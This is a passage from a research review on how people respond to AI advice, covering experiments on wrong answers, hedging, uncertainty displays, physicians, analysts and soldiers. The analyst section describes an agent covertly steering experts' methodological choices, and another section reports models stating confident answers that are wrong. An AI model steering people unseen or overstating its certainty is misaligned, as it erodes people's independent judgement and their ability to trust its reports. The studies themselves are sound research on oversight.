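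The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, participants responded the same way to a life-sized humanoid in the room and to a projection of it. In the second, people reversed 68 percent of contradicted answers when the robot was an animated humanoid, 69 percent when it was a talking machine without a human shape, and 65 percent when the same machine used only text. The talking robots repeated their objections and thanked people for changing their minds, which could have pressured participants. Since the text-only version was almost as influential, this pressure probably explains only a small part of the result.

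### An AI that was nearly always wrong

Participants in the drone task had to choose an answer, but people in the film-question experiments mentioned earlier could decline. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five of these experiments, with 3,132 people in total. Each participant got the same six questions, including one about the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would tend to invent an answer.

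The drop in declined questions described above comes from the first experiment. The drop was even larger in the second, from 44 percent of questions without AI to 3 percent with it. The other three experiments also varied whether accuracy affected pay. Participants in the paid groups gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table shows percentages of all questions.

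| Experiment | Pay for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, with confidence ratings (812 people) | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Same experiment | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| AI on request, with pay reminders (843 people) | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| Same experiment | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| AI answer shown automatically (853 people) | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
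| Same experiment | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have accepted a wrong answer to a question they would otherwise have got right. People with AI were also much more confident. In the experiment that measured confidence, their average rating without pay was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without AI. With pay, the averages were 74 and 38.

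Pay made people more careful with the AI. When they had to request its answers, they did so for 5.4 of the six questions without pay and 4.9 with it. In the next experiment, the figures were 5.3 and 4.5. They also got more questions right with pay. The AI's answers were equally bad either way, so the improvement must have come from what participants did. This suggests that some of them could have done better without pay but didn't make the effort. The researchers didn't record whether people looked up answers elsewhere, which might account for part of the gain.

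Even so, access to the AI cost people money. Judging from the percentages, the average person in the experiment with pay reminders lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI, compared with about 3 cents without it. The incentive was small, and the researchers acknowledge that larger stakes might have had more effect.

Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the answer is more than 50 percent likely to be right, so someone who believed that the AI was usually right had good reason to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was wrong, people's reluctance to decline can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, but this doesn't follow. The fall in declining could have come from a reasonable but mistaken belief about the AI, from the persuasive effect of a fluent answer, or from both.

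Because the experiments used only questions that the AI got wrong, they can't show whether access to AI makes people less accurate overall. A typical set of questions would include many that the AI gets right. The researchers found that stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the film questions correctly, though all those tested failed on the hardest one. The experiments also can't show how well people tell good advice from bad, which would require both kinds. The researchers say that nobody has tested whether people decline as rarely when the AI is usually correct.

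Participants also did not answer before seeing the AI's answer, so the comparison between groups shows that the AI did harm on average, but not how often it changed a person's judgement.

### Why advice can also lower confidence

Wrong AI advice made people much more confident in the film experiments, but contradictory advice lowered confidence in a 440-person experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, published in August 2026. Salvador (2026) reports in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* that participants had a short conversation with another player and decided how much money to give them. They then predicted how much the other player had given in return, rated their confidence, saw what they believed was an AI's estimate, and made a final prediction. The researchers set the estimate above or below each participant's first prediction so that it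 always contradicted them.

Confidence was lower after the advice, and it fell most among people who rejected the advice and kept their own answer. In the drone task, participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed also became less confident, by 8 or 9 points, while agreement raised confidence by 16 points.

The two sets of results are consistent if the effect of advice depends on what a person thinks before seeing it. An AI's answer would give some confidence to someone who has no idea which vehicle a film character drives, but would give someone who has already made a prediction a reason to doubt that prediction. The subject may matter too, because people may expect an AI to know facts about films but not how generous a stranger will be. No experiment here tests these explanations separately by changing only the order of prediction and advice or only the subject.

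Soleimanof and Neufeld also gave advice to every participant, so people might have become less confident just because they answered a second time. That is less likely to explain the difference between those who accepted the advice and those who rejected it. But participants chose whether to accept the advice, so other differences between the two groups could be responsible.

In one study, among people whose confidence matched their accuracy well, 48 percent of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14 percent of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Relying on advice when unsure is a good strategy only if people are more likely to be wrong when they feel unsure.

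None of these experiments measured perceived control, which is separate from confidence, so a fall in confidence after contradictory advice is not evidence that people felt less in control.

### Judging an adviser without learning the right answer

The students who used the algorithm selectively knew its accuracy, had practised with feedback on easy images, and could check its recommendations on those images against what they saw. Participants in the drone task could judge the robot only by whether it agreed with them. People often judge real advisers under similar conditions. For example, a doorkeeper who turns a visitor away may never learn the visitor's age.

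Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias*, studied how people judge an AI when they cannot check its answers. Their 34 participants had two seconds to decide whether each face they saw was a photograph or AI-generated, and then saw an AI's answer. Participants believed the AI judged each face independently, but the researchers had scripted it to agree with the participant 75 percent of the time. Over 560 trials, participants were right only half the time and never learned which faces were real. They rated the AI's reliability at regular intervals.

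In theory, people can judge an adviser's reliability from how often it agrees with them, but only if they know their own accuracy. Suppose a person is right about 80 percent of the faces and an independent AI agrees with them 75 percent of the time. The AI must then be right about 92 percent of the time (0.80 × 0.92 + 0.20 × 0.08 ≈ 0.75). But someone who is only guessing will agree with any independent AI about half the time, however accurate it is. The participants in this experiment were at chance, so they could not judge the AI's reliability from its agreement with them, although anyone who overestimated their own ability would have thought they could.

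Many participants' ratings stayed close to their personal average, while others' rose or fell markedly over the session, even though the AI's behaviour followed the same script throughout. Roeder and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found a signal that varied with these changes. It occurred about half a second before the AI's answer appeared, while participants were still looking at the face and deciding whether it was real. The signal was strongest when the participant judged a face to be real and the AI then agreed.

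The researchers suggest that people partly used their own confidence to judge the AI. A participant might credit the AI for agreeing when they felt sure about a series of faces, but not when they felt unsure. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't ask participants how confident they were in each answer, so the link to confidence is inferred from what similar brain signals have meant in other studies. The association was also positive for 25 participants but negative for 9. The journal *eLife* assessed the study as useful but considered its theoretical framework and experimental design incomplete, partly because the task structure was unclear.

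Participants also couldn't change their answers after seeing the AI's, so the experiment measured their beliefs about the adviser, not their reliance on it. If the interpretation is right, though, more practice won't help people with unclear evidence decide how far to follow an adviser. They need to know how good the adviser is, and without the correct answers they may judge it by how sure they feel about their own guesses.

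## Do people discount a recommendation that is itself unclear?

A doorkeeper who never learns visitors' real ages has little chance of judging how accurate the program is. The program could help by showing a confidence level with each answer, so the doorkeeper knows when to look more closely at the visitor's face. If answers marked "possibly" are right less often than those without it, the doorkeeper should rely on them less.

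But unclear advice is often correct, so discounting it can also do harm. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which is about AI advice whose parts can contradict each other, counts overriding correct advice separately from overriding wrong advice. Someone who discounts every unclear recommendation will override both kinds more often.

### Hedged wording

The phrase that introduces an AI's answer can greatly change how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4 percent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92 percent of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". Phrases between these extremes had less predictable effects. People relied on 68 percent of answers that began "I'm fairly sure it's" but 52 percent of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", although few speakers could explain how the two phrases differ. All the listed percentages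 are multiples of four, so each probably comes from about 25 responses, and this 16-point gap may reflect only four of them.

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, the best-known experiment on hedging, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of the questions, and everyone could look things up elsewhere. For one group, half of the AI's answers included a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", and a third saw no hedges.

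People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement appeared to come from people following fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the two wordings work differently, since a real but smaller effect could also miss significance.

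The improvement is surprising because the researchers had added the hedges at random, so hedged answers were right as often as the others. If people had rejected some hedged answers without further thought, they would have rejected about as many right answers as wrong ones. More of them must have checked the hedged answers or used their own knowledge. A hedge can therefore help by prompting people to check an answer, even when it is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

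People who can't check a recommendation rely on its hedges to judge how likely it is to be right, but the hedges of language models, the programs behind chatbots, are often uninformative. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models hedged little because they favoured helpful and decisive answers. In a 2023 study it cites, models reported an average confidence of 94 percent regardless of how good their explanations were. A person who trusts every unhedged answer from such a model will follow many wrong ones.

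### Scores, highlighted words and colours

Programs can also display uncertainty as numbers or colours. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) adapted the medical task of Kim and colleagues to compare several of these displays. The 192 participants saw four right and four wrong answers from GPT-4o-mini. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red. The table shows percentages estimated from the researchers' statistical models.

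| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 83 | 52 | 66 |
| One score for the whole answer | 77 | 55 | 62 |
| A score for each step | 82 | 52 | 65 |
| Highlighted words | 89 | 57 | 65 |

None of the displays made people more selective about which answers they agreed with. Highlighting raised overall agreement from 67 to 73 percent, with similar increases for right and wrong answers. The single score and the step scores did not reliably change agreement, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

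One likely reason is that the model was often confident when it was wrong. The researchers deliberately kept such answers because current models produce them. Showing low uncertainty makes a recommendation less ambiguous, so it gives people no reason to discount a mistake. An answer with only a few red words may even have looked more trustworthy than an unmarked one.

People who saw the step scores were less confident in their own answers and searched the web less often, on 25 percent of questions compared with 34 percent for people who saw no uncertainty information. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for looking things up. The first-person hedges seem to have had the opposite effect on web searching, although the two experiments differed in more than the form of the warning.

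Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, reported a better result for showing confidence levels. Their 108 participants answered each of 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes first alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of additional support. The 18 people in the confidence group saw the AI's confidence and an estimate of their own. Their accuracy improved significantly, but their trust in the AI did not change significantly.

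The researchers suggest that confidence levels helped people match their trust to the AI's accuracy, but higher accuracy alone doesn't show this. People might have improved just by following more of the AI's suggestions, which were right 77 percent of the time. A better test would compare how often people switched to right and to wrong suggestions, with and without confidence levels, but the published figures combine all six groups. When people's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer 42 percent of the time. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they switched to an incorrect answer 46 percent of the time. Overall, they were no more likely to switch to a right suggestion than to a wrong one.

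Showing an AI's confidence as a colour is simpler than showing it as a number, but it can hide differences that matter. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people to choose replies to customers' emails. An AI ranked eight possible replies and showed its confidence in each as either a decimal or a traffic light. Participants learned that its first choice was right 80 percent of the time. The decimal and traffic-light groups differed significantly on three of the ten emails.

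| Email | AI's confidence in its first and second choices | Correct with decimals | Correct with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | Not reported | 96 percent | 80 percent |
| Sixth | 0.50 (yellow) and 0.24 (red) | 96 percent | 84 percent |
| Ninth | 0.57 (yellow) and 0.43 (yellow) | 66 percent | 88 percent |

Markus and colleagues note that the AI ranked the right reply second for the sixth and ninth emails. In the sixth, the red light may have led people to dismiss that reply, although the AI still gave it a 24 percent chance. In the ninth, two yellow lights did not show which reply the AI had ranked first, so people had to choose for themselves. People shown decimals could see that the AI ranked a wrong reply first, and a third of them got the email wrong. If this explanation is right, people did better with the more ambiguous recommendation because it steered them less towards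 the wrong reply.

However, this interpretation is based on two emails, and the researchers could not explain the difference on the fourth email. None of the three differences would remain significant after a standard correction for testing nine emails (everyone got the tenth right). The experiment also had no group without a confidence display, so it can't show whether either display was better than none.

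### Several answers at once

A program can also list every answer that it can't rule out. Such a list is called a prediction set, and the most common way to build one is conformal prediction. Suppose the makers of a program that estimates age from photographs want its lists to include the visitor's real age 90 percent of the time. They run it on photographs of people whose ages they know, and it scores how well each possible age fits each face. They choose a cut-off score that puts the real age on the list for 90 percent of these photographs. When a new visitor arrives, the program lists every age that scores above the cut-off. A sharp photograph might produce "19 or 20", while a blurred one might produce every age from 17 to 26.

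*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) compared these sets with fixed-length lists in three tasks, and people were more accurate with the conformal sets in all three. Both offered alternatives, but only the conformal sets got longer when the model was less certain. People therefore seem to have benefited from seeing how uncertain the model was, or from having fewer answers to consider when it was more certain. The accuracy figures don't show whether people gave less weight to longer lists.

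It is also unclear how much weight people should have given the lists. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that the best use of a prediction set is not fully defined. The 90 percent is an average over many cases, like a program's advertised accuracy, so lists with one age might include the right answer 98 percent of the time and lists with ten ages 82 percent of the time. A plain list also doesn't show which of its ages is most likely.

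When the only possible answers are "over 21" and "under 21", a set that includes both gives the doorkeeper no recommendation to follow or discount, so the doorkeeper has to judge the person's age from their face.

### Making advice less precise on purpose

People who weigh information badly may decide better with less of it. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this with 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists read real loan applications and approved the applicants they expected to repay on time. They earned 10 cents for each correct decision.

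Each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions. In one they saw only the application, and in another they also saw the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, from 0 to 100. In the other three they learned only whether this estimate was above or below 30, 50 or 70.

| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68 percent |
| The AI's exact score | 70 percent |
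| Whether the score was above 30 | 69 percent |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74 percent |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67 percent |

Specialists decided correctly 4 percentage points more often with the coarse signal at 50 than with the exact score, and 6 points more often than with no AI. They also decided about 3 seconds faster with the coarse signal than with the exact score. But they would have been right 82 percent of the time if they had always approved applications scoring above 50 and rejected the rest. The AI had already used everything in the application, so their own reading added no useful information.

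The advantage of the coarse signal comes from how people combine the AI's score with their own view. Suppose that half of all applicants repay, that the AI gives one applicant a score of 60, and that the specialist's own reading suggests a 35 percent chance. The right decision is to follow the AI and approve. A specialist prone to correlation neglect will treat the two as independent and multiply the odds:

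exact score: (0.60 / 0.40) × (0.35 / 0.65) = 0.81, or a 45 percent chance of repayment

Now suppose the specialist knows only that the score is above 50, and that 80 percent of such applicants repay:

coarse signal: (0.80 / 0.20) × (0.35 / 0.65) = 2.15, or a 68 percent chance of repayment

The specialist wrongly rejects the applicant after seeing the exact score but correctly approves the applicant after seeing the coarse signal. The specialist's reasoning is still mistaken, but the coarse signal groups this applicant with stronger ones, so the mistake no longer changes the decision.

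The same grouping can do harm. If the AI's score is 95 and the specialist's own estimate is 15 percent, the exact score gives a combined estimate of 77 percent, and the specialist correctly approves the applicant. With the coarse signal, the combined estimate is 41 percent, and the specialist wrongly rejects the applicant. Coarsening therefore helps only if cases like the previous one are more common or more consequential than cases like this one.

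The position of the line also matters. With a line at 70, an applicant who scores 60 gets the same message as one who scores 10, which pushes the specialist towards a wrong rejection. With a line at 30, an applicant who scores 40 gets the same message as one who scores 90. This may be why neither signal beat the exact score.

These results don't show that people do better with vague recommendations in general. "Above 50" makes the better choice clearer than a score of 57 does, even though it leaves open how confident the AI is. The specialists also seem to have understood the signals, because they approved more applicants after a "yes" when the cutoff was higher. When they could choose, 69 wanted the exact score, but 45 preferred a coarse signal and 35 no AI at all.

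Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found no such advantage in fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and they could search the web. They were right 68.9 percent of the time without AI and 72.3 percent when they saw GPT-4o's exact probability that a statement was true. A "stoplight" version sorted statements into three groups and showed only each group's average probability (24, 57 or 81 percent). Participants who saw this version were right 72.5 percent of the time, which is not statistically different from the result with exact probabilities.

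This could be because the fact-checkers could find evidence that the AI lacked, while the loan specialists could not. When the AI gave a statement a 50 percent chance of being true, the fact-checkers still got it right 62 percent of the time. The stoplight also had a middle group and showed numbers, so it did not push people towards one answer as clearly as "above 50" did. For now, the case for coarse signals is strongest where people have little to add to the AI's information but tend to override its advice.

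The fact-checking experiment also provides the best evidence on whether people discount uncertain advice by the right amount. Participants spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its advice was least clear, at a probability of 50 percent. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how participants combined the AI's probability with their own evidence, and found that they responded to differences in the AI's probability about as strongly as they should have. Their main error was to trust their own evidence too much, which is why they did worse than the AI when it was confident. The estimate depends on assumptions about how people form beliefs, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

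### A range instead of a track record

In all these experiments the message itself was uncertain. In August 2026, Nguyen registered a trial in which the AI's reliability is uncertain instead. Participants estimate the calories in three photographed meals, see an AI's estimate for each, and revise their own. Nguyen plans to recruit 300 people in three groups. One group of 125 reads that the AI was accurate in 80 of 100 test cases. Another group of 125 reads that it was accurate in somewhere between 65 and 95 of 100, and that no more precise figure is available. The other 50 people read nothing about accuracy. An estimate counts as accurate if it is within 15 percent of the true value.

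The range has the same midpoint as the single figure, so only people's attitudes to ambiguity should make a difference. Nguyen predicts that the range will lower the weight of advice among people who dislike ambiguity and raise it among people who like it. The trial can detect a change of about 0.15 in either direction for the people with the strongest preferences. With a drop of that size, someone who first estimates 500 calories and sees advice of 700 might move to 600 after reading the single figure, but only to 570 after reading the range. The two effects could cancel out, so the groups might have the same average weight even if the prediction is correct.

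Data collection for Nguyen's trial is due to run until December 31, 2026, and the registry lists no results. The sample is too small to rule out an effect of the expected size, so the prediction could still be right even if the trial finds no significant effect. The registry also lists no results for Listo (2023), *Decision-Making under Algorithmic Recommendation*, an earlier trial of whether people's attitudes to ambiguity predict how readily they accept personalised recommendations.

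Participants could give the advice less weight because they dislike not knowing the AI's exact accuracy, or because they found the statement confusing or remembered only the 65. Only the first reason is a dislike of ambiguity, so Nguyen asks participants how clear the statement was and, separately, how certain they feel about the AI's accuracy. The range should make them less certain without making the statement less clear. Participants also give their lowest, highest and best estimates of the AI's accuracy, so it will be easy to spot anyone who read "65 to 95" as "about 65".

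## Do professionals resist wrong or arbitrary advice?

Most people in the advice experiments so far were students or online volunteers. Professionals might be harder to mislead because they know their subject, but they might also be used to trusting the tools they work with. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking other evidence, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice that would have improved the decision. The loan specialists leaned towards aversion, since they would have decided better by always following the AI. In two sets of experiments from 2026, physicians and data analysts mostly followed the AI, even though its advice was wrong or arbitrary.

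### Physicians who saw their patients' outcomes

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice an AI's mistake if their own patients' recoveries contradicted it. The physicians, recruited online, imagined treating an invented disease with a drug still in development. Each saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

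The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug was useless, as 70 percent recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each labeled group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer.

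| Experiment and measure | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89 percent | 56 percent | |
| Effective drug: rated effectiveness | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78 percent | 37 percent | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 68 | 47 | 0 |

The physicians' choices helped hide the AI's mistake. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. A physician who counted recoveries would conclude that the AI was right, although the difference came entirely from treating more patients in the first group.

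To find the mistake, the physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients only. About 19 of 27 recovered in one group and 12 of 17 in the other. That comparison is hard to make from memory when patients from the two groups arrive in random order. The samples were also small enough for the two rates to differ by about 14 percentage points by chance. A careful physician could therefore have found no support for the labels, but could not have ruled out a modest difference in sensitivity.

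The ratings in the second experiment are harder to justify. The average physician left about 25 patients untreated, and roughly 18 of them recovered anyway. If 70 percent of patients recover without a drug, no drug can raise the recovery rate by more than 30 percentage points, yet physicians gave average ratings of 68 and 47.

The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which was also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Physicians may have rated how often recovery followed treatment and ignored the patients they hadn't treated. Vinas and colleagues call the result an illusion of causality, which tends to arise when treatment and recovery are both common.

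This can't fully explain why physicians rated the useless drug 20 points lower for the "low sensitivity" group, since treated patients recovered equally often in both groups. Physicians may have taken the label itself as evidence. They also saw fewer recoveries after treatment in that group, about 8 compared with 16, because they had treated fewer of its patients. Physicians who treated more of these patients did rate the drug as more effective for them. But the causation could run in either direction, because a physician who thinks a drug works will also prescribe it more.

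The researchers had expected physicians to follow the labels more closely if they considered the AI reliable or had a positive attitude towards AI in general. In the first experiment, neither belief in the AI's reliability nor attitude towards AI predicted how differently physicians treated the two groups. A physician may follow a label because it is the only information on the screen, without having a strong opinion about its source.

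Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing else about each patient, and nobody told them that the AI was untested. Physicians also learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a good reason not to. This defence is stronger for the first few patients than for the final ratings, when the physicians were assessing a drug they had already used dozens of times.

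Following the labels also meant fewer recoveries when the drug worked. The average physician withheld it from about 13 "low sensitivity" patients, and about 7 more of them would have recovered with it. The researchers mention no side effects or shortage, so even a less effective drug would have been worth giving. Two earlier experiments by the same team found similar behaviour among members of the public, although those labels did not explicitly come from an AI. Medical training doesn't seem to have helped much, at least with an unfamiliar disease.

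### Analysts whose adviser followed a coin flip

The AI was wrong in the physicians' task. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial that instead tested how experts respond to advice that is defensible but arbitrary. Herdağdelen was in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the AI used in the trial, and Joren and Tamkin work there. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the researchers wanted to test the assumption that an AI agent may write the code and offer advice but the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

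The participants were 50 analysts who practised causal inference, the branch of statistics for working out what causes what. They used Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, to evaluate a paid advisory service at a fictional farming cooperative. 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that about 40 percent of the cooperative's members had signed up for the service, and that the board wanted to know whether to subsidise it for everyone or close it. The board thought the service worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent, but had not said how to measure productivity.

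The analysts therefore had to make four decisions, each with two reasonable options, before they could recommend anything. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes several of these options. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, gives the share of analysts who agreed with the agent on each decision.

| Decision | The two options | Chose the agent's option |
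|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92 percent |
| How to weight the farms | All equally, or larger farms more | 90 percent |
| How to compare farms | Changes before and after enrolment, or levels with statistical adjustments | 82 percent |
| Which farms to assess | Those enrolled, or the whole membership | 81 percent |

Such decisions can determine the answer. Suppose the service raises yields by 8 percent on small farms and 1 percent on large ones, half of the farms are small, and the large farms have 80 percent of the land. The average gain is 4.5 percent if every farm counts equally, which passes the board's test, but 2.4 percent if farms are weighted by land, which fails. Both calculations are valid, and the choice between them depends on whether the board cares more about the typical member or the total harvest.

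A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. It could not misrepresent the data, and it had to change its position if the evidence went against it. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned preference.

Across the four decisions, they chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. Agreement would have been 50 percent if the agent had no influence, because the coin would have matched the analyst's choice half the time by luck. Suppose the agent's preference settled some share of the decisions and the coin matched half of the rest:

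agreement = share settled by the agent + ½ × (1 − share settled by the agent)

Analysts agreed with the agent 86 percent of the time, so the agent determined 72 percent of the decisions. Analysts chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the other, which is the main effect that Herdağdelen and colleagues report.

Some analysts had already taken a side before the agent made its case. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, they switched 60 percent of the time when the agent favoured the other option and 6 percent of the time when it agreed with them. The agent therefore influenced people who already had an opinion, not only those without one.

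The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Analysts, who could also recommend a one-year trial, recommended extending the service to all farms 54 percent of the time when the agent favoured it and 36 percent when it did not. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that the effect on the overall recommendation was significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the main analysis, which adjusted for analysts' characteristics (p = 0.069). The evidence was clearer by this stage because analysts had a number to compare with the board's threshold.

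That number, however, depended on decisions the agent had already influenced. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could reject the agent's final advice and still reach a conclusion that the coin flips had largely determined.

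### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. In a survey, 52 percent of respondents rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But when Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

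Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, quoted by 凤凰网, called this classic subconscious manipulation. That seems too strong, because although the agent hid the origin of its preference, it stated its arguments openly and the analysts could examine them. The analysts' failure to mention the agent is also weak evidence that they had forgotten its role. Someone asked why they measured yield per hectare will naturally give the reason for doing so, wherever they first heard it.

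According to Obozrevatel, the agent influenced analysts who considered the recommendation their own about as much as those who gave the agent more credit. Analysts' ratings of ownership were therefore a poor guide to how far the agent had shaped their recommendations. These ratings measure something close to what Kong calls decision-level agency, though analysts rated the recommendation as a whole rather than each of the four decisions.

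The ratings can't show whether the agent lowered the analysts' sense of control, because that would require asking comparable people who worked alone the same question. Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent, but they had less experience on average. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The difference in experience may explain much of this gap, but the agent may also have prevented errors, which would be a good reason to listen to it.

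### Why this is not over-reliance in the usual sense

The usual count of over-reliance doesn't apply to the farming task because neither option was wrong. Herdağdelen and colleagues instead measured deference, or how far the analysts let the agent decide for them. They could do this because assignment was random, so it could affect the analysts' choices only through the agent.

Such deference can be reasonable. TecnoAndroid argues that someone who follows a convincing and methodologically sound argument has not given up intellectual autonomy. An analyst with no preference between two good options also loses nothing by taking the one the agent suggests.

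A coin flip decided which option the agent recommended, and it would have argued just as hard for the other one. An analyst who knew this would treat the argument as one-sided and ask to hear the case for the other option. The analysts didn't know, so they could reasonably take the recommendation as a sign of which option was better. They were mistaken about that, although the answers they reached were not necessarily wrong.

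Outside the experiment, an agent's preferences come from its training rather than a coin flip. That could be better if the preferences reflect good statistical practice, but teams that use the same model may then all lean the same way. Mediafax reports the researchers' concern that several teams could reach similar conclusions because they share a model, not because they checked each other's work independently. A board that saw five such reports could mistake them for independent confirmation, like a doctor who counts an AI's flag as a second opinion when it is based on the same features of the scan.

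The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work. The trial covered one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers made the agent's preferences strong to measure their influence. A typical agent might mention both options or express no preference.

### Soldiers and targeting systems

Military evidence is more mixed, and militaries have reason to worry about both kinds of error. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

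Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were similar in age and education. In an imagined military scenario, participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers reasoned that cadets might follow algorithms too readily, because they expect to fight at high speed and know their own limits, or might be more careful, because West Point teaches them about AI and they expect to use it when lives are at stake.

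The results favoured the second prediction. Cadets were less prone to distorted judgement than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training helped but say they can't prove it. The public answered an earlier survey, so they may have had less experience with AI at the time. Only 45 percent of the cadets contacted completed the survey, and those who did may have been more careful than their classmates. Cadets also differ from serving officers, who might have to decide in minutes while under attack.

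Soldiers in another study resisted AI advice more strongly. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, tested a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting. According to its abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel provided strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was likely to harm civilians. Adding features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

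The word "aversion" implies that the advice would have improved the decision. Researchers often can't establish that for a strike that may kill civilians, because they have no answer to mark as correct, just as there was no correct way to weight the farms. A soldier who demands more certainty before such a strike may be responding properly to the harm a mistake could do. According to a reader's comment on the blog, however, the experiments compared recommendations from an AI with those from human analysts. If so, the aversion was a preference for the human source, which general caution about strikes can't explain.

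The experiments may also differ from real operations. Another comment quotes the article's passage on reports that operators approved targets from Lavender, an Israeli system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues say that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Even if those reports were wrong, soldiers may scrutinise an AI more when they know researchers are watching.

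Lower aversion is not always an improvement, either. In an experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. Explanations made the AI more convincing whether it was right or wrong, so they raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Overall, the students gained about 3 points, but only because the AI was usually right.

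### Why some professionals defer and others refuse

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. The physicians and analysts had no human adviser, so those experiments couldn't have detected a preference for human advice. A soldier might give an AI's recommendation considerable weight and still trust the same recommendation more from a colleague. That soldier would count as deferential by the analysts' measure but averse by a measure that compares AI with human advisers.

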